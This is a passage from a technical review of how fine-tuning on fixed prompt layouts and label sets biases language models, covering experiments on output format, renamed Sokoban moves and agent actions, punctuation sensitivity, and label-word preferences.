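Training on mathematics in a different layout from MMLU preserved the letter answers almost completely in the MMLU layout, but not in the mathematics layout. After Qwen3 had learned MMLU with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and mathematics with "Problem:" and "Result:", it answered MMLU questions with letters in 99.99% of cases under the first pair of labels and 13.30% under the second. Its MMLU accuracy was 70.65% and 23.81% respectively. Swapping the layouts reversed the pattern with a smaller gap, as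 the model gave letters in 96.08% of cases under "Problem:" and "Result:" and 71.72% under "Question:" and "Answer:".

The mathematical skill transferred between layouts. Qwen3's GSM8K accuracy was initially about 22% in both layouts. After training in the Problem/Result layout alone, it reached 67.10% in that layout and 67.63% in the other. So a skill can transfer to prompts that the habit learned alongside it barely affects. This also rules out the explanation that the MMLU answers were preserved because the model had learned less from the maths problems.

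Using different layouts for training and testing does less to preserve format-following in models that have already been instruction-tuned. Before maths training, the instruction-tuned Llama followed the requested format on 92.34% of MMLU questions in the Question/Answer layout. This fell to 47.59% after GSM8K training in the same layout and to 44.10% after training in the other layout. Qwen3 fell from 85.89% to zero when the training and test layouts matched, and to 32.12% when they differed.

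On the larger maths dataset, using the Problem/Result layout cut the share of Qwen3's answers that broke the Question/Answer instruction from 63.7% to 31.5%, but Qwen2.5's share barely changed (99.9% to 99.5%). Instruction tuning had exposed these models to many layouts and may have trained them to respond to different layouts in the same way, so that behaviour learned in one also appears in another. Ren and colleagues could not test this because the records of that training are not public. Their clearest evidence therefore comes from models they had deliberately trained for one layout.

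### How far the habit spreads

*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) found that models with little pre-training depend more on the prompt wording used in fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pre-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, as well as the finished Llama 3 8B. They tested the fine-tuned models with the training template, an ordinary written instruction, and the bare input, including four solved examples in every prompt.

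Early versions of OLMo did much better when the test prompt matched the training template. The fully pre-trained models did about as well with a written instruction as with the training template, and both OLMo and Llama did worst with the bare input. Sun and Dredze concluded that further pre-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and that fine-tuning on a fixed template does not remove this ability. However, their comparison varied the wording of the prompt but kept the required answer the same, so it cannot show whether an instruction would be enough to make the model give a different kind of answer.

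Training OLMo on classification lowered its scores on text-generation tasks by an average of 61.4%, and the same training lowered Llama's by 61.0%. Training OLMo on text generation changed its classification scores by an average of 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each figure is the change in score divided by the original score, averaged across the test datasets.

The scoring partly explains that asymmetry. Sun and Dredze graded classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model was not penalised if it would have written a paragraph instead of a label. OLMo's classification scores were also close to chance before fine-tuning, so they could not fall much. When the original model had to write its own answers, it scored zero on all four classification datasets they checked. Ren and colleagues instead looked at what the models wrote, and found that training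 on long solutions can severely disrupt short answers.

The third premise is therefore sound for output format, at least for some models and some prompts. A fine-tuned model may give the kind of answer it was trained to give even when a solved example or an explicit instruction calls for another. The experiments do not support the stronger claim that this happens with every prompt. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on English-to-French translation. Its BLEU score fell from 23.85 to 3.77 for German and from 19.89 to 4.02 for Romanian, but its TriviaQA score fell only from 44.69 to 37.09. The German and Romanian prompts used the same "Translate … to …" template as the French training data, while the trivia questions did not. As in the experiments with two layouts, performance fell most where the new prompts most resembled the training prompts.

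## Input format bias

Input format bias is a model's reliance on the way its training prompts were worded and laid out. A model with this bias may ignore an instruction that matters because that instruction never changed during training. It may also change its answer when someone alters a detail that doesn't matter, such as a colon or a capital letter. Researchers test for ignored instructions by changing the rules in the prompt so that the correct response changes, and for oversensitivity by changing only the prompt's appearance, which leaves the correct response the same.

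### A changed rule in a card game

Much of the recent debate about ignored instructions goes back to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. In the paper's card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24. The training prompts included the rule that jacks, queens and kings count as 10. In the test prompts, these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them.

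The other task was to follow directions through city streets. During training, the model made turns by naming a compass direction such as "north", but in the test it had to use relative directions such as "left".

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT so that it would answer in a usable form. They then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. The table shows the scores under the changed rules. The card game score is the share of hands solved within five attempts, and the navigation score is the share of individual steps that were correct.

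| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. The paper's sample route contains both kinds of direction, as in "turn left to face east". If the test routes did too, the model only had to copy a different word from the route.

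The card scores are harder to interpret because the new rule also made the arithmetic harder by giving some cards values above 10, the maximum under the training rule. The paper's sample prompt for the new rule also repeats the old rule where it describes the answer format, so the actual test prompts may have contained the same contradiction.

Chu and colleagues concluded that the cause was SFT itself and not the data. To check this, they trained a model on card-game examples that included failed attempts and feedback on them, and it still got worse under the new rule. But these additions only made the attempts more varied. Face cards apparently always counted as 10 in training, so the model could still get every training example right without reading the rule.

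RL made no progress on Llama without SFT beforehand, because the model's answers were too long and unstructured. RL also couldn't fix a model that, after too much SFT, got fewer than 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule.

### Renamed moves in Sokoban

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether the data were the cause. They used the same card game, along with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid.

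Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name the next move in puzzles on a 6 × 6 grid with one box. A search program solved the puzzles to produce 3,981 training positions, each paired with a good next move. Every training prompt used the same four names for the moves: Up, Down, Left and Right.

They then renamed the moves without changing the difficulty of the puzzles. One version used the numbers 1 to 4, another the letters A to D, and a third the arbitrary symbols *, &, 1 and M. The prompt explained what each name meant. Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles and Llama 92% with the original names, but neither model solved any with the new ones.

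Lin and colleagues also measured how often a response used one of the permitted names, whether or not the move was good. This share was high early in training and then dropped quickly. Training therefore seems to have weakened the models' existing ability to follow the instruction.

### The fake environment

A score of zero with the new names might mean that the names confuse the model so much that it can no longer find a good move, or that it finds the right move but writes the old name for it.

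Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment" to separate the two. Its prompts give the new names, but the game accepts only the old ones. Suppose the best move is up, and the prompt defines 1 as up and 3 as left. The possible responses then score as follows.

| Response | Renamed game | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|
| "1" (right move, new name) | Correct | Wrong |
| "Up" (right move, old name) | Wrong | Correct |
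| "3" (wrong move, new name) | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Left" (wrong move, old name) | Wrong | Wrong |

A model can do well in the fake environment only if it plays well and ignores the new names, so a confused model would fail there too. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, close to their scores on the ordinary game. They could still play Sokoban, but they no longer followed the move names given in the prompt.

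The card game gave the same result for Llama. After training with face cards worth 10, it solved 71% of hands under that rule and none when the cards were worth 5 or 7. When the prompt gave a new value but the scoring used the old one, it solved 68%. Qwen's score also fell, from 61% to 23% when face cards were worth 5 and to 25% when they were worth 7, but it solved only 1% of hands when the prompt and scoring differed in this way. Applying the old rule therefore cannot explain most of Qwen's loss.

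Renaming a move changes both the prompt and the label space, because the names are also the permitted answers. The card rule isolates input format better, since the answer is a formula whatever value a king has. Llama failed on both, which suggests that a model can learn to ignore fixed wording even when the form of the answer stays the same.

### Random names for the moves

If the models ignored the names because the names never changed, changing them in every example should fix the problem. Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which move each word stood for. "Up" might be "lantern" in one example and "copper" in the next, so a model cannot determine the right word without using the prompt. In the card game, they similarly varied the value of the face cards.

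The table shows the Sokoban results, including those for RL.

| Model and training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT with fixed names | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, SFT with random names | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% | 0% |
| Qwen, RL | 90% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama, SFT with fixed names | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, SFT with random names | 91% | 89% | 91% | 85% | 0% |
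| Llama, RL | 43% | 18% | 28% | 10% | 0% |

Both models now did almost as well with new names as with the original ones, and their scores in the fake environment dropped to zero. Scores on the original game fell by only 7 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama. The training method was still SFT, so SFT does not inevitably cause the failure to read the names, at least in this game.

RL also made Qwen handle new names much better than SFT with fixed names did, but it did not remove the bias. Qwen's score still fell from 90% with the original names to 55% with the symbols. The Llama result is less informative because Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary puzzles after RL.

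The comparison between RL and SFT is not quite fair, because the RL models first had ten steps of SFT on solutions with written reasoning, whereas the SFT models in the table learned to give only the move. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on written reasoning with fixed names, it scored 73% with letters, 80% with numbers and 22% with symbols. The first two scores are close to those for RL, so part of RL's advantage may come from writing out the reasoning, which lets the model restate the rules. Lin and colleagues also cite other research that attributes the advantage to RL changing the model less than SFT does.

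### Harder puzzles and larger numbers

Learning to read the names did not make the models better at Sokoban. The next table shows Qwen's scores on puzzles harder than any in its training data.

| Qwen's SFT data | Larger grid, one box | Small grid, two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Moves only, random names | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Written reasoning, fixed names | 53% | 57% | 28% |
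| Written reasoning, random names | 74% | 58% | 40% |

With moves only, random names lowered all three scores. Written reasoning helped on puzzles with two boxes. Combining reasoning with random names gave the best results on every puzzle type, and also solved 97% to 100% of the puzzles with renamed moves. Llama's results were similar. It solved 30% of the hardest puzzles with the combination, compared with 8% after ordinary SFT.

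The card game shows why reading a rule should be distinguished from being able to apply it. When face cards were worth 5 or 7, training on varied rules raised Qwen's scores from about 24% to 70%, and Llama's from zero to 64% and 72%. When they were worth 11, 12 and 13, as in the original test by Chu and colleagues, Qwen scored 7% and Llama 6% after the same training.

The larger numbers were probably the obstacle. Models trained on answers alone also scored only 2% to 4% on hands that contained a number from 14 to 19. Training on written reasoning, even with the face-card rule held constant, raised both models to 86% under the 11, 12 and 13 rule. Lin and colleagues wrote that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Their results support this for instructions but not for the card test, where the SFT models seem to have struggled mostly with arithmetic.

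The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had already trained on each game with RL. They kept only its correct solutions. The best recipe therefore depends on RL to produce its data, so it isn't a complete alternative to RL. This doesn't affect the main experiment with random names, which used moves from the search program.

The study covers only two games and two models. For each training method, it reports the checkpoint with the highest average test score, excluding the fake environment from the average. Choosing checkpoints by their test scores makes the results look somewhat better than they would be in practice. This is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 84%, but it makes gaps of a few points hard to interpret.

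Later research raised similar doubts about comparisons of SFT and RL. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that RL often trains on more data, because the model makes several attempts at each problem. In their mathematics experiments, RL used eight attempts per problem, while SFT used only one correct solution. SFT did about as well as RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics when they gave it the same number of attempts. The best mixture came mostly from a model already trained with RL, as in the Sokoban recipe.

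### Agents that use named actions

The Sokoban result matters more if it also holds in practical software. AI agents carry out tasks by calling named actions or tools, and developers often fine-tune them on records of a stronger model's actions. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the action names in 16 test environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept a full description of what each action did.

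They tested four models before and after this kind of fine-tuning. The table gives the models' success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

| Model | Fine-tuned? | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | No | 7.5% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemma3 4B | Yes | 30.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma3 12B | No | 22.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma3 12B | Yes | 46% | 31.5% | 13% |
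| Qwen3 8B | No | 46% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 51% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | No | 50.5% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 55% | 44% | 36% |

Renaming the actions made little consistent difference before fine-tuning, so it did not in itself make the tasks much harder. After fine-tuning, it lowered every score. With symbols, all four fine-tuned models did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, though Gemma3 4B did so by only half a point. With synonyms, the Gemma models kept part of their gain, while the Qwen models again scored lower than they had without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning harmed the Qwen models in particular in the stricter sense, because they handled both kinds of renaming better without it.

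The effect varies widely between environments. When actions were renamed, AgentLM-14B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 and 3.1 in an online shopping task but stayed at about 38 in a database task. Scores can also fall without fine-tuning on agent records. GPT-5-mini, which Gu, Li and colleagues used as a comparison without such fine-tuning, dropped from 36.2 to 1.25 in the shopping task when symbols replaced the action names.

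RL does not reliably prevent input format bias in agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) reports that agents trained by RL on one prompt wording succeeded with that wording and failed with others. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), an agent trained by SFT tended to keep calling the old tools after the tools changed, while one trained by RL switched to the new tools only in some cases.

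Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that rewards alone may not be enough, because if the tools never change during training, an agent earns as much reward by relying on familiar names as by reading the descriptions. In their tests on agents trained with RL, unfamiliar changes to the tools cut accuracy by nearly 25%. Training on varied interfaces helped, but agents still did worse after kinds of change they had not seen. Training with random names may therefore teach a model to read names but not everything else that might change.

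### Punctuation and layout

Changing a colon to a dash in a prompt often changes a model's answer, even though the question is the same. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They varied capitalisation, spacing, separators and the labels for answer options. For example, one prompt might begin with "Question:" and list its options as A) and B), while another begins with "QUESTION-" and lists them as 1. and 2. For each task they compared ten formats and calculated the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

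They then fine-tuned the models on examples in many formats using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The fine-tuned models were much more accurate than the same models with two solved examples in the prompt. But the spread was significantly smaller for only one of the eight models. It was larger for another and not significantly different for the other six.

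The gain in accuracy also depended on the training data. When Seleznyov and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 50,000 short-answer examples from a different collection, again in varied formats, accuracy fell below that of models without fine-tuning.

Varied formats thus had much less effect here than random names did in Sokoban. This may be because a Sokoban model that ignored the random names got its training examples wrong, so training directly discouraged the shortcut. Changing only the punctuation does not change the correct answer, so a model can learn to answer well in each training format without learning that the format is irrelevant.

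Measured sensitivity to format also depends on how researchers score the answers. All eight models were more sensitive when Seleznyov and colleagues scored written answers than when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities. Scoring by probabilities also hid most of the damage to output format in the MMLU tests.

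These results don't show whether narrow fine-tuning causes the sensitivity, because Seleznyov and colleagues did not report a model fine-tuned on a single format. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared fine-tuning on one template per dataset with fine-tuning on several, using templates with larger changes in wording and structure. They fine-tuned four pre-trained models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. The table shows the average score on the worst template for each test dataset, measured by overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L, out of 100).

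| Model | No fine-tuning, four solved examples | Fine-tuned, one template per dataset | Fine-tuned, several templates per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 29.6 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.9 | 41.6 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.6 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 51.9 | 45.8 |

Fine-tuning with one template per dataset lowered the worst-template score only for Qwen3 8B, which was by far the strongest of the four models before fine-tuning. The other three improved, even though only the models without fine-tuning were given solved examples from the test task. Several templates were better than one for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. For two of the four models, then, a single template helped, but less than several did. Even the single-template models were trained on 48 datasets, so their prompts were far more varied than those in Sokoban.

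The models were still sensitive to wording when trained on more templates. Under every training method that Sadrieh and Štefánik tried, the gap between the best and worst templates remained between 40% and 57% of performance.

Larger models are less sensitive to punctuation and layout. On ten of the tasks used by Seleznyov and colleagues, the average spread across formats was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. The two larger models still varied by 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Seleznyov and colleagues tested these two models, both now old, without further fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of their stability would remain after training on a single format.

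## Label-space bias

A model fine-tuned on questions whose only answers are "True" and "False" may keep favouring those words when a prompt allows others. This is label-space bias, and it can take two forms. The model may give an answer that the prompt does not permit, as the Sokoban models did when they kept using the old names for the moves. Or it may give only permitted answers but favour the familiar ones, for instance by rarely answering "Maybe" because its training data offered only "Yes" and "No". Image classifiers can likewise stop predicting classes that are missing from their fine-tuning data.

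### Label preferences that exist without fine-tuning

Models favour some answers over others even without task-specific training. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts these preferences into three types by source. All three can arise in in-context learning, which does not change the model's weights.

Vanilla-label bias is a model's tendency to predict certain label words regardless of the rest of the prompt. One likely cause is that some label names are more common than others in the pre-training text. Context-label bias comes from the template and the solved examples in the prompt. For example, models tend to repeat the label of the last example or the most frequent label among the examples. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which all eight examples had the same label, such as "cat". The accuracy of three models on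 a four-way classification task fell from 78–92% to zero. With randomly assigned labels it was still 45–73%, so leaving the other labels out of the examples reduced accuracy more than assigning labels at random.

Domain-label bias comes from the kind of text that the model has to classify. Fei and colleagues demonstrated it on tweets that the model GPT-J had to label "hate" or "neutral". When they replaced the tweet with random English words, GPT-J had no preference. When they drew the random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. They measured the bias as

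½ Σ |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the dataset)|,

where the sum runs over the labels y. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias here is 0.45.

The correction for all three biases was to divide each label's probability by the probability it received for random words from the dataset. On three sets of tweets, this raised GPT-3's average F1 score (which balances missed and mistaken predictions) from 47.4 to 61.8. An instruction-tuned version improved almost as much, from 58.5 to 71.9. A strong label preference in a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning caused it. Researchers need to compare the same model on the same prompts before and after training.

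### A model that answers "True" to everything

After training on RTE, mT5 answered "True" or "False" when asked for translations and summaries. It might have learned to answer in one word (format bias) or to use those particular words (label-space bias). Answering "True" to a summary request is consistent with both, but a test that still asks for a single word and changes the permitted words can distinguish them.

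| Prompt | If the model learned to answer in one word | If it learned to answer "True" or "False" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the museum was shut in March. Correct or Wrong? | "Correct" or "Wrong" | "True" or "False" |
| In which month did the museum close its east wing? | "March" | "True" or "False" |
| Summarise the article in a paragraph. | One word, possibly "True" | "True" or "False" |

Two results from Wang and colleagues come close to this test. Their RTE model answered "True" or "False" even to trivia questions, where a model that had only learned to give short answers could have given a short name. Their model trained on the answers A to D scored about zero on WiC, where guessing "True" or "False" would have scored 50%. It had largely stopped giving either word, even though both are short.

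The Sokoban experiment is the most direct example, since the new names for the moves were at least as short as the old ones. In all these cases the habit was tied to particular labels, but format habits can also arise without a label set, as when maths-trained models wrote out long solutions to multiple-choice questions.

### "Yes" and "No" against "Correct" and "Wrong"

Gu and colleagues offered some evidence for the label-space part of their claim. They compared their method, PICL, with their copy of MetaICL on the 105 tasks of their benchmark. PICL did better on 77 tasks, MetaICL did better on 24, and the two tied on four. Most of the tasks that MetaICL won were classification tasks with the answers "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False", and its three largest wins were all yes-or-no tasks. Two of PICL's three largest wins were text-generation tasks, and one was a classification task with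 the answers "Correct" and "Wrong". Gu and colleagues concluded that MetaICL had overfitted to specific labels.

This comparison is suggestive, but the tasks differ in more than their labels. For example, the task with the labels "Correct" and "Wrong" involves judging whether a reason is plausible, and MetaICL might have performed poorly on it with any pair of labels.

They also tested on seven classification datasets kept out of the task-specific training. The table shows accuracy with four solved examples in the prompt. Self-Sup, another method, trains a model on four tasks built automatically from text.

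| Dataset | Permitted answers | Untouched model | Self-Sup | MetaICL | PICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Yes, No | 50.8 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 54.5 |
| CB | Yes, No, Maybe | 68.1 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Negative, Positive | 67.5 | 55.0 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | Negative, Positive | 50.3 | 59.7 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | Five, from Terrible to Great | 24.4 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 34.8 |
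| Subj | Objective, Subjective | 57.7 | 50.3 | 63.5 | 66.8 |
| AG News | Four news topics | 67.5 | 50.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |

RTE is the only dataset on which MetaICL beat PICL. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because some of MetaICL's training tasks also used the labels "Yes" and "No". On CB, a similar task that adds the label "Maybe", MetaICL did slightly worse than the original model. Both results fit label-space bias. But MetaICL also beat the original model on all three film-review datasets, with its largest gain on one of them, although its training had excluded sentiment tasks. A preference for "Yes" and "No" evidently did not stop it from improving with other labels. The small loss on CB is also weak evidence, because scores vary by several points with the choice of examples.

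Gu and colleagues attribute the failure of the Self-Sup baseline to a narrow label space. One of its four training tasks has only the answers "True" and "False", and they suggest that this biased the model's output. Self-Sup averaged 51.4 over the seven datasets, against 55.2 for the original model. However, they scored these datasets by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a tendency to write "True" could have lowered the scores only by disturbing the model's preferences among the other labels. The explanation is more plausible for the 105-task benchmark, where the models wrote their own answers and Self-Sup scored 30.5 against 34.3. Without a run that leaves out the true-or-false task, though, the other three training tasks could equally be the cause.

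### Twenty pairs of label words

A fairer test keeps the task the same and changes only the label words. *Guess the Instruction! Flipped Learning Makes Language Models Stronger Zero-Shot Learners* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with 20 roughly equivalent label pairs, such as "yes"/"no" and "agree"/"disagree". It compares the instruction-tuned model T0 with a smaller model trained in reverse, to predict the instruction from the answer.

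With the original labels on RTE, the 11-billion-parameter T0 had an F1 score of 80.9, against 71.0 for the 3-billion-parameter reverse-trained model. But averaged over the 20 pairs, T0 was 19.7 points behind. It also trailed by 26.6 and 31.9 points on two datasets it had been trained on, so a lack of training on the task is unlikely to explain those gaps. T0 did best mostly with labels it had seen in training, and when a task also allowed an unfamiliar answer such as "maybe", its predictions were heavily skewed towards "yes" and "no".

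This is stronger evidence for label-space bias than the results of Gu and colleagues. It does not show that instruction tuning made T0 worse with unfamiliar labels, because Ye and colleagues did not run the same test on the original pre-trained model. The reverse-trained model is also an unusual comparison, since it never has to produce a label.

### The pull of familiar words

Pre-trained models already find some label words much easier than others. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, trained models on between 4 and 256 examples of RTE, using different words for "entailed" and "not entailed". They divided the words into four groups:

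- "yes" and "no"
- pairs with a similar meaning, such as "true" and "false"
- arbitrary pairs, such as "cat" and "dog"
- reversed pairs, such as "no" for entailed and "yes" for not entailed

ALBERT, a small pre-trained model without instruction tuning, and T0 both learned fastest with "yes" and "no" as labels. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with these labels than with the same two reversed. The models learned more slowly even with sensible alternatives such as "agree" and "disagree", and the gap did not close until they had seen 256 examples. With many arbitrary pairs, median accuracy was still below 60% after 64 examples, on a task where guessing scores about 50%.

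The label words mattered more than the instruction. T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question ("Does the paragraph start with 'the'?") answered with "yes" or "no" than from a proper entailment question answered with "cat" or "dog". Much of this is reasonable, since "yes" should be easier to use as a label than "cat" for a model that has already learned what "yes" means. But given the result for ALBERT, some of MetaICL's trouble with "Correct" and "Wrong" may have come from pre-training.

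In more recent experiments, label names also had a strong effect of their own. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, studied small models that return a probability for each option a user supplies. Each option has a short name and a written definition. On three classification tasks, the model LAYA-TD scored 84.9% with both names and definitions, 85.6% with names alone, and 79.7% when the researchers replaced the names with A, B and so on. When they put each definition under the name of a different class, it scored 13.6%. The model could use the definitions, but it followed the names when the two disagreed.

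Another model, VON, normally receives only the definitions of the options, so it scored 85.1% whatever the options were called. When Azizi and colleagues added the names to its input without changing its weights, its score under misleading names fell to 22.8%. Training on a fixed set of labels is unlikely to have caused this drop, because VON does not normally receive the names. Ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families also lost 30 to 55 points when names and definitions conflicted.

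A strong response to a label's name indicates label-space bias only if training favoured that name and the model relies on it more than it did before. Training can also change how models handle new names. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) reports that training with several wordings for each label improved accuracy on unfamiliar ordinary words but not on abbreviations or opaque codes. Perhaps this training helps a model use meanings it has already learned, which a code does not have.

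### Instructions cut down to a list of labels

If label words matter this much, much of what instruction tuning teaches might be which answers are permitted. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this on Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection from which Gu and colleagues took their 105 tasks. They trained models on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 others. In one version, each prompt included the task's full definition. In the other, a list of permitted answers replaced the definition for classification tasks, and other tasks had no definition.

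Training with short task definitions worked almost as well as training with full ones. LLaMA 7B got 4.4% of classification questions right before training, 59.2% after training with full definitions, and 56.6% after training with short ones, which is 95% of the gain. On tasks that require written text, it scored 14.3 before training, 48.8 with full definitions and 45.8 with none, which is 91% of the gain. But the prompts still contained a solved example, from which a model could infer much of what was in the missing definition.

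Kung and Peng then measured how well a program would do by picking at random from the permitted answers. The table compares this program with T5, which they instruction-tuned themselves, and with T0.

| Source of the answers | Share that were permitted labels | Share that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 after tuning on one example per task | 97% | 43% |
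| Random choice among the permitted labels | 100% | 42.6% |
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% |
| T0, restricted to the permitted labels | 100% | 51.3% |

With one training example per task, T5 improved by 30 points without doing noticeably better than guessing. It had learned to answer with a permitted label but little about which one to choose. With 200 examples per task, it reached 52%. The shuffled-label test showed that mT5 also learned the permitted labels before it learned to choose between them.

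T0 scored worse than guessing when its output was unrestricted, because more than a third of its answers were not permitted labels. Restricting its output to those labels added 17 points with no further training, so the original score greatly understated its ability to tell the labels apart. Kung and Peng do not report what T0 produced instead of the permitted labels, so it is unclear how often it used words from its own training.

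These results show how much of a benchmark gain can come from the label space. But T5 trained on hundreds of tasks with many different label lists, and each prompt included the right list, so the model did not simply learn to favour one set of labels. Choosing from the list in the prompt is a useful general skill and nearly the opposite of label-space bias.

### Familiar labels and missing lists

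Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, divided the definitions more finely, marking every passage as describing the input, the action, the output, the list of labels or the meaning of the labels. They then removed one kind of passage at a time, retrained the model and tested it on new tasks with the same kind of passage removed. The table gives the classification scores of a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, measured by overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L).

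| Task definition in training and testing | Score |
|---|---|
| Full definition | 70.8 |
| Task category, reasoning type, domain and label list only | 73.4 |
| No description of the input | 64.9 |
| No explanation of the labels | 61.3 |
| No label list | 60.5 |
| Neither explanation nor list | 55.3 |
| No definition | 55.6 |
| Random choice among the permitted labels | 53.4 |

Removing all the information about labels lowered performance as much as removing the whole definition, and the model then did barely better than guessing. A short form with the label list and three other facts about the task did slightly better than the full text. That form contains more than the list Kung and Peng used, so the two experiments test slightly different things.

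Yin and colleagues also separated tasks whose labels had appeared in training from those with new labels. Without the label list, scores fell by 15.9 points on tasks with new labels but rose by 0.1 on tasks with familiar ones. The models had evidently retained the familiar label sets and could use them without being given the list. Label-space bias can arise from this retention, but the result does not show harm, because any model would struggle to guess an unfamiliar, unlisted label. The prompts did include two solved examples, but two examples cannot show every label when a task has three or more.

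Removing the explanations of the labels lowered scores by 13.2 points on tasks with familiar labels but only 6.1 on tasks with new ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that models need the explanations to distinguish the meanings that one word has in different tasks. "Yes" might mean that a hypothesis follows in one dataset and that a question has an answer in another. If so, familiarity with a label can be a handicap when the prompt does not explain its new meaning. Kung and Peng found a much smaller drop when they removed such explanations, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

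### Two measures of label bias

In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) used two measures to compare label bias before and after instruction tuning. They tested five pre-trained models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and an instruction-tuned version of each on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

The BiasScore looks at probabilities. Reif and Schwartz averaged the probability p̄(y) that a model gave each label y, with equal weight for every true label, and compared it with an even split among the |Y| labels:

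BiasScore = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − 1/|Y||.

The relative standard deviation (RSD) looks at the chosen answers. It measures how unevenly accuracy is spread over the labels:

RSD = √( (1/|Y|) Σ (accᵢ − acc)² ) / acc,

where accᵢ is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is label i, and acc is the overall accuracy. Two imaginary models on a yes-or-no task with equally common answers show how far the measures can disagree.

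| Model's behaviour | BiasScore | RSD |
|---|---|---|
| Gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question | 0.05 | 1 |
| Gives "yes" 0.99 when it is correct and 0.49 when it is not | 0.24 | 0 |

The first model answers "yes" every time, yet its average probabilities are almost even. The second gets every answer right, although its probabilities lean towards "yes".

Instruction tuning reduced label bias as measured by RSD. With no more than two solved examples in the prompt, RSD was around 0.9 for the pre-trained models and lower, though still at least 0.6, for the instruction-tuned ones. But the instruction-tuned models often had a higher BiasScore. Instruction tuning therefore spread correct answers more evenly over the labels but often made the average probabilities more lopsided. Some of the fall in RSD follows from its formula, which divides by accuracy. If accuracy rises by the same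 amount on every label, RSD falls even though the gaps between labels are unchanged.

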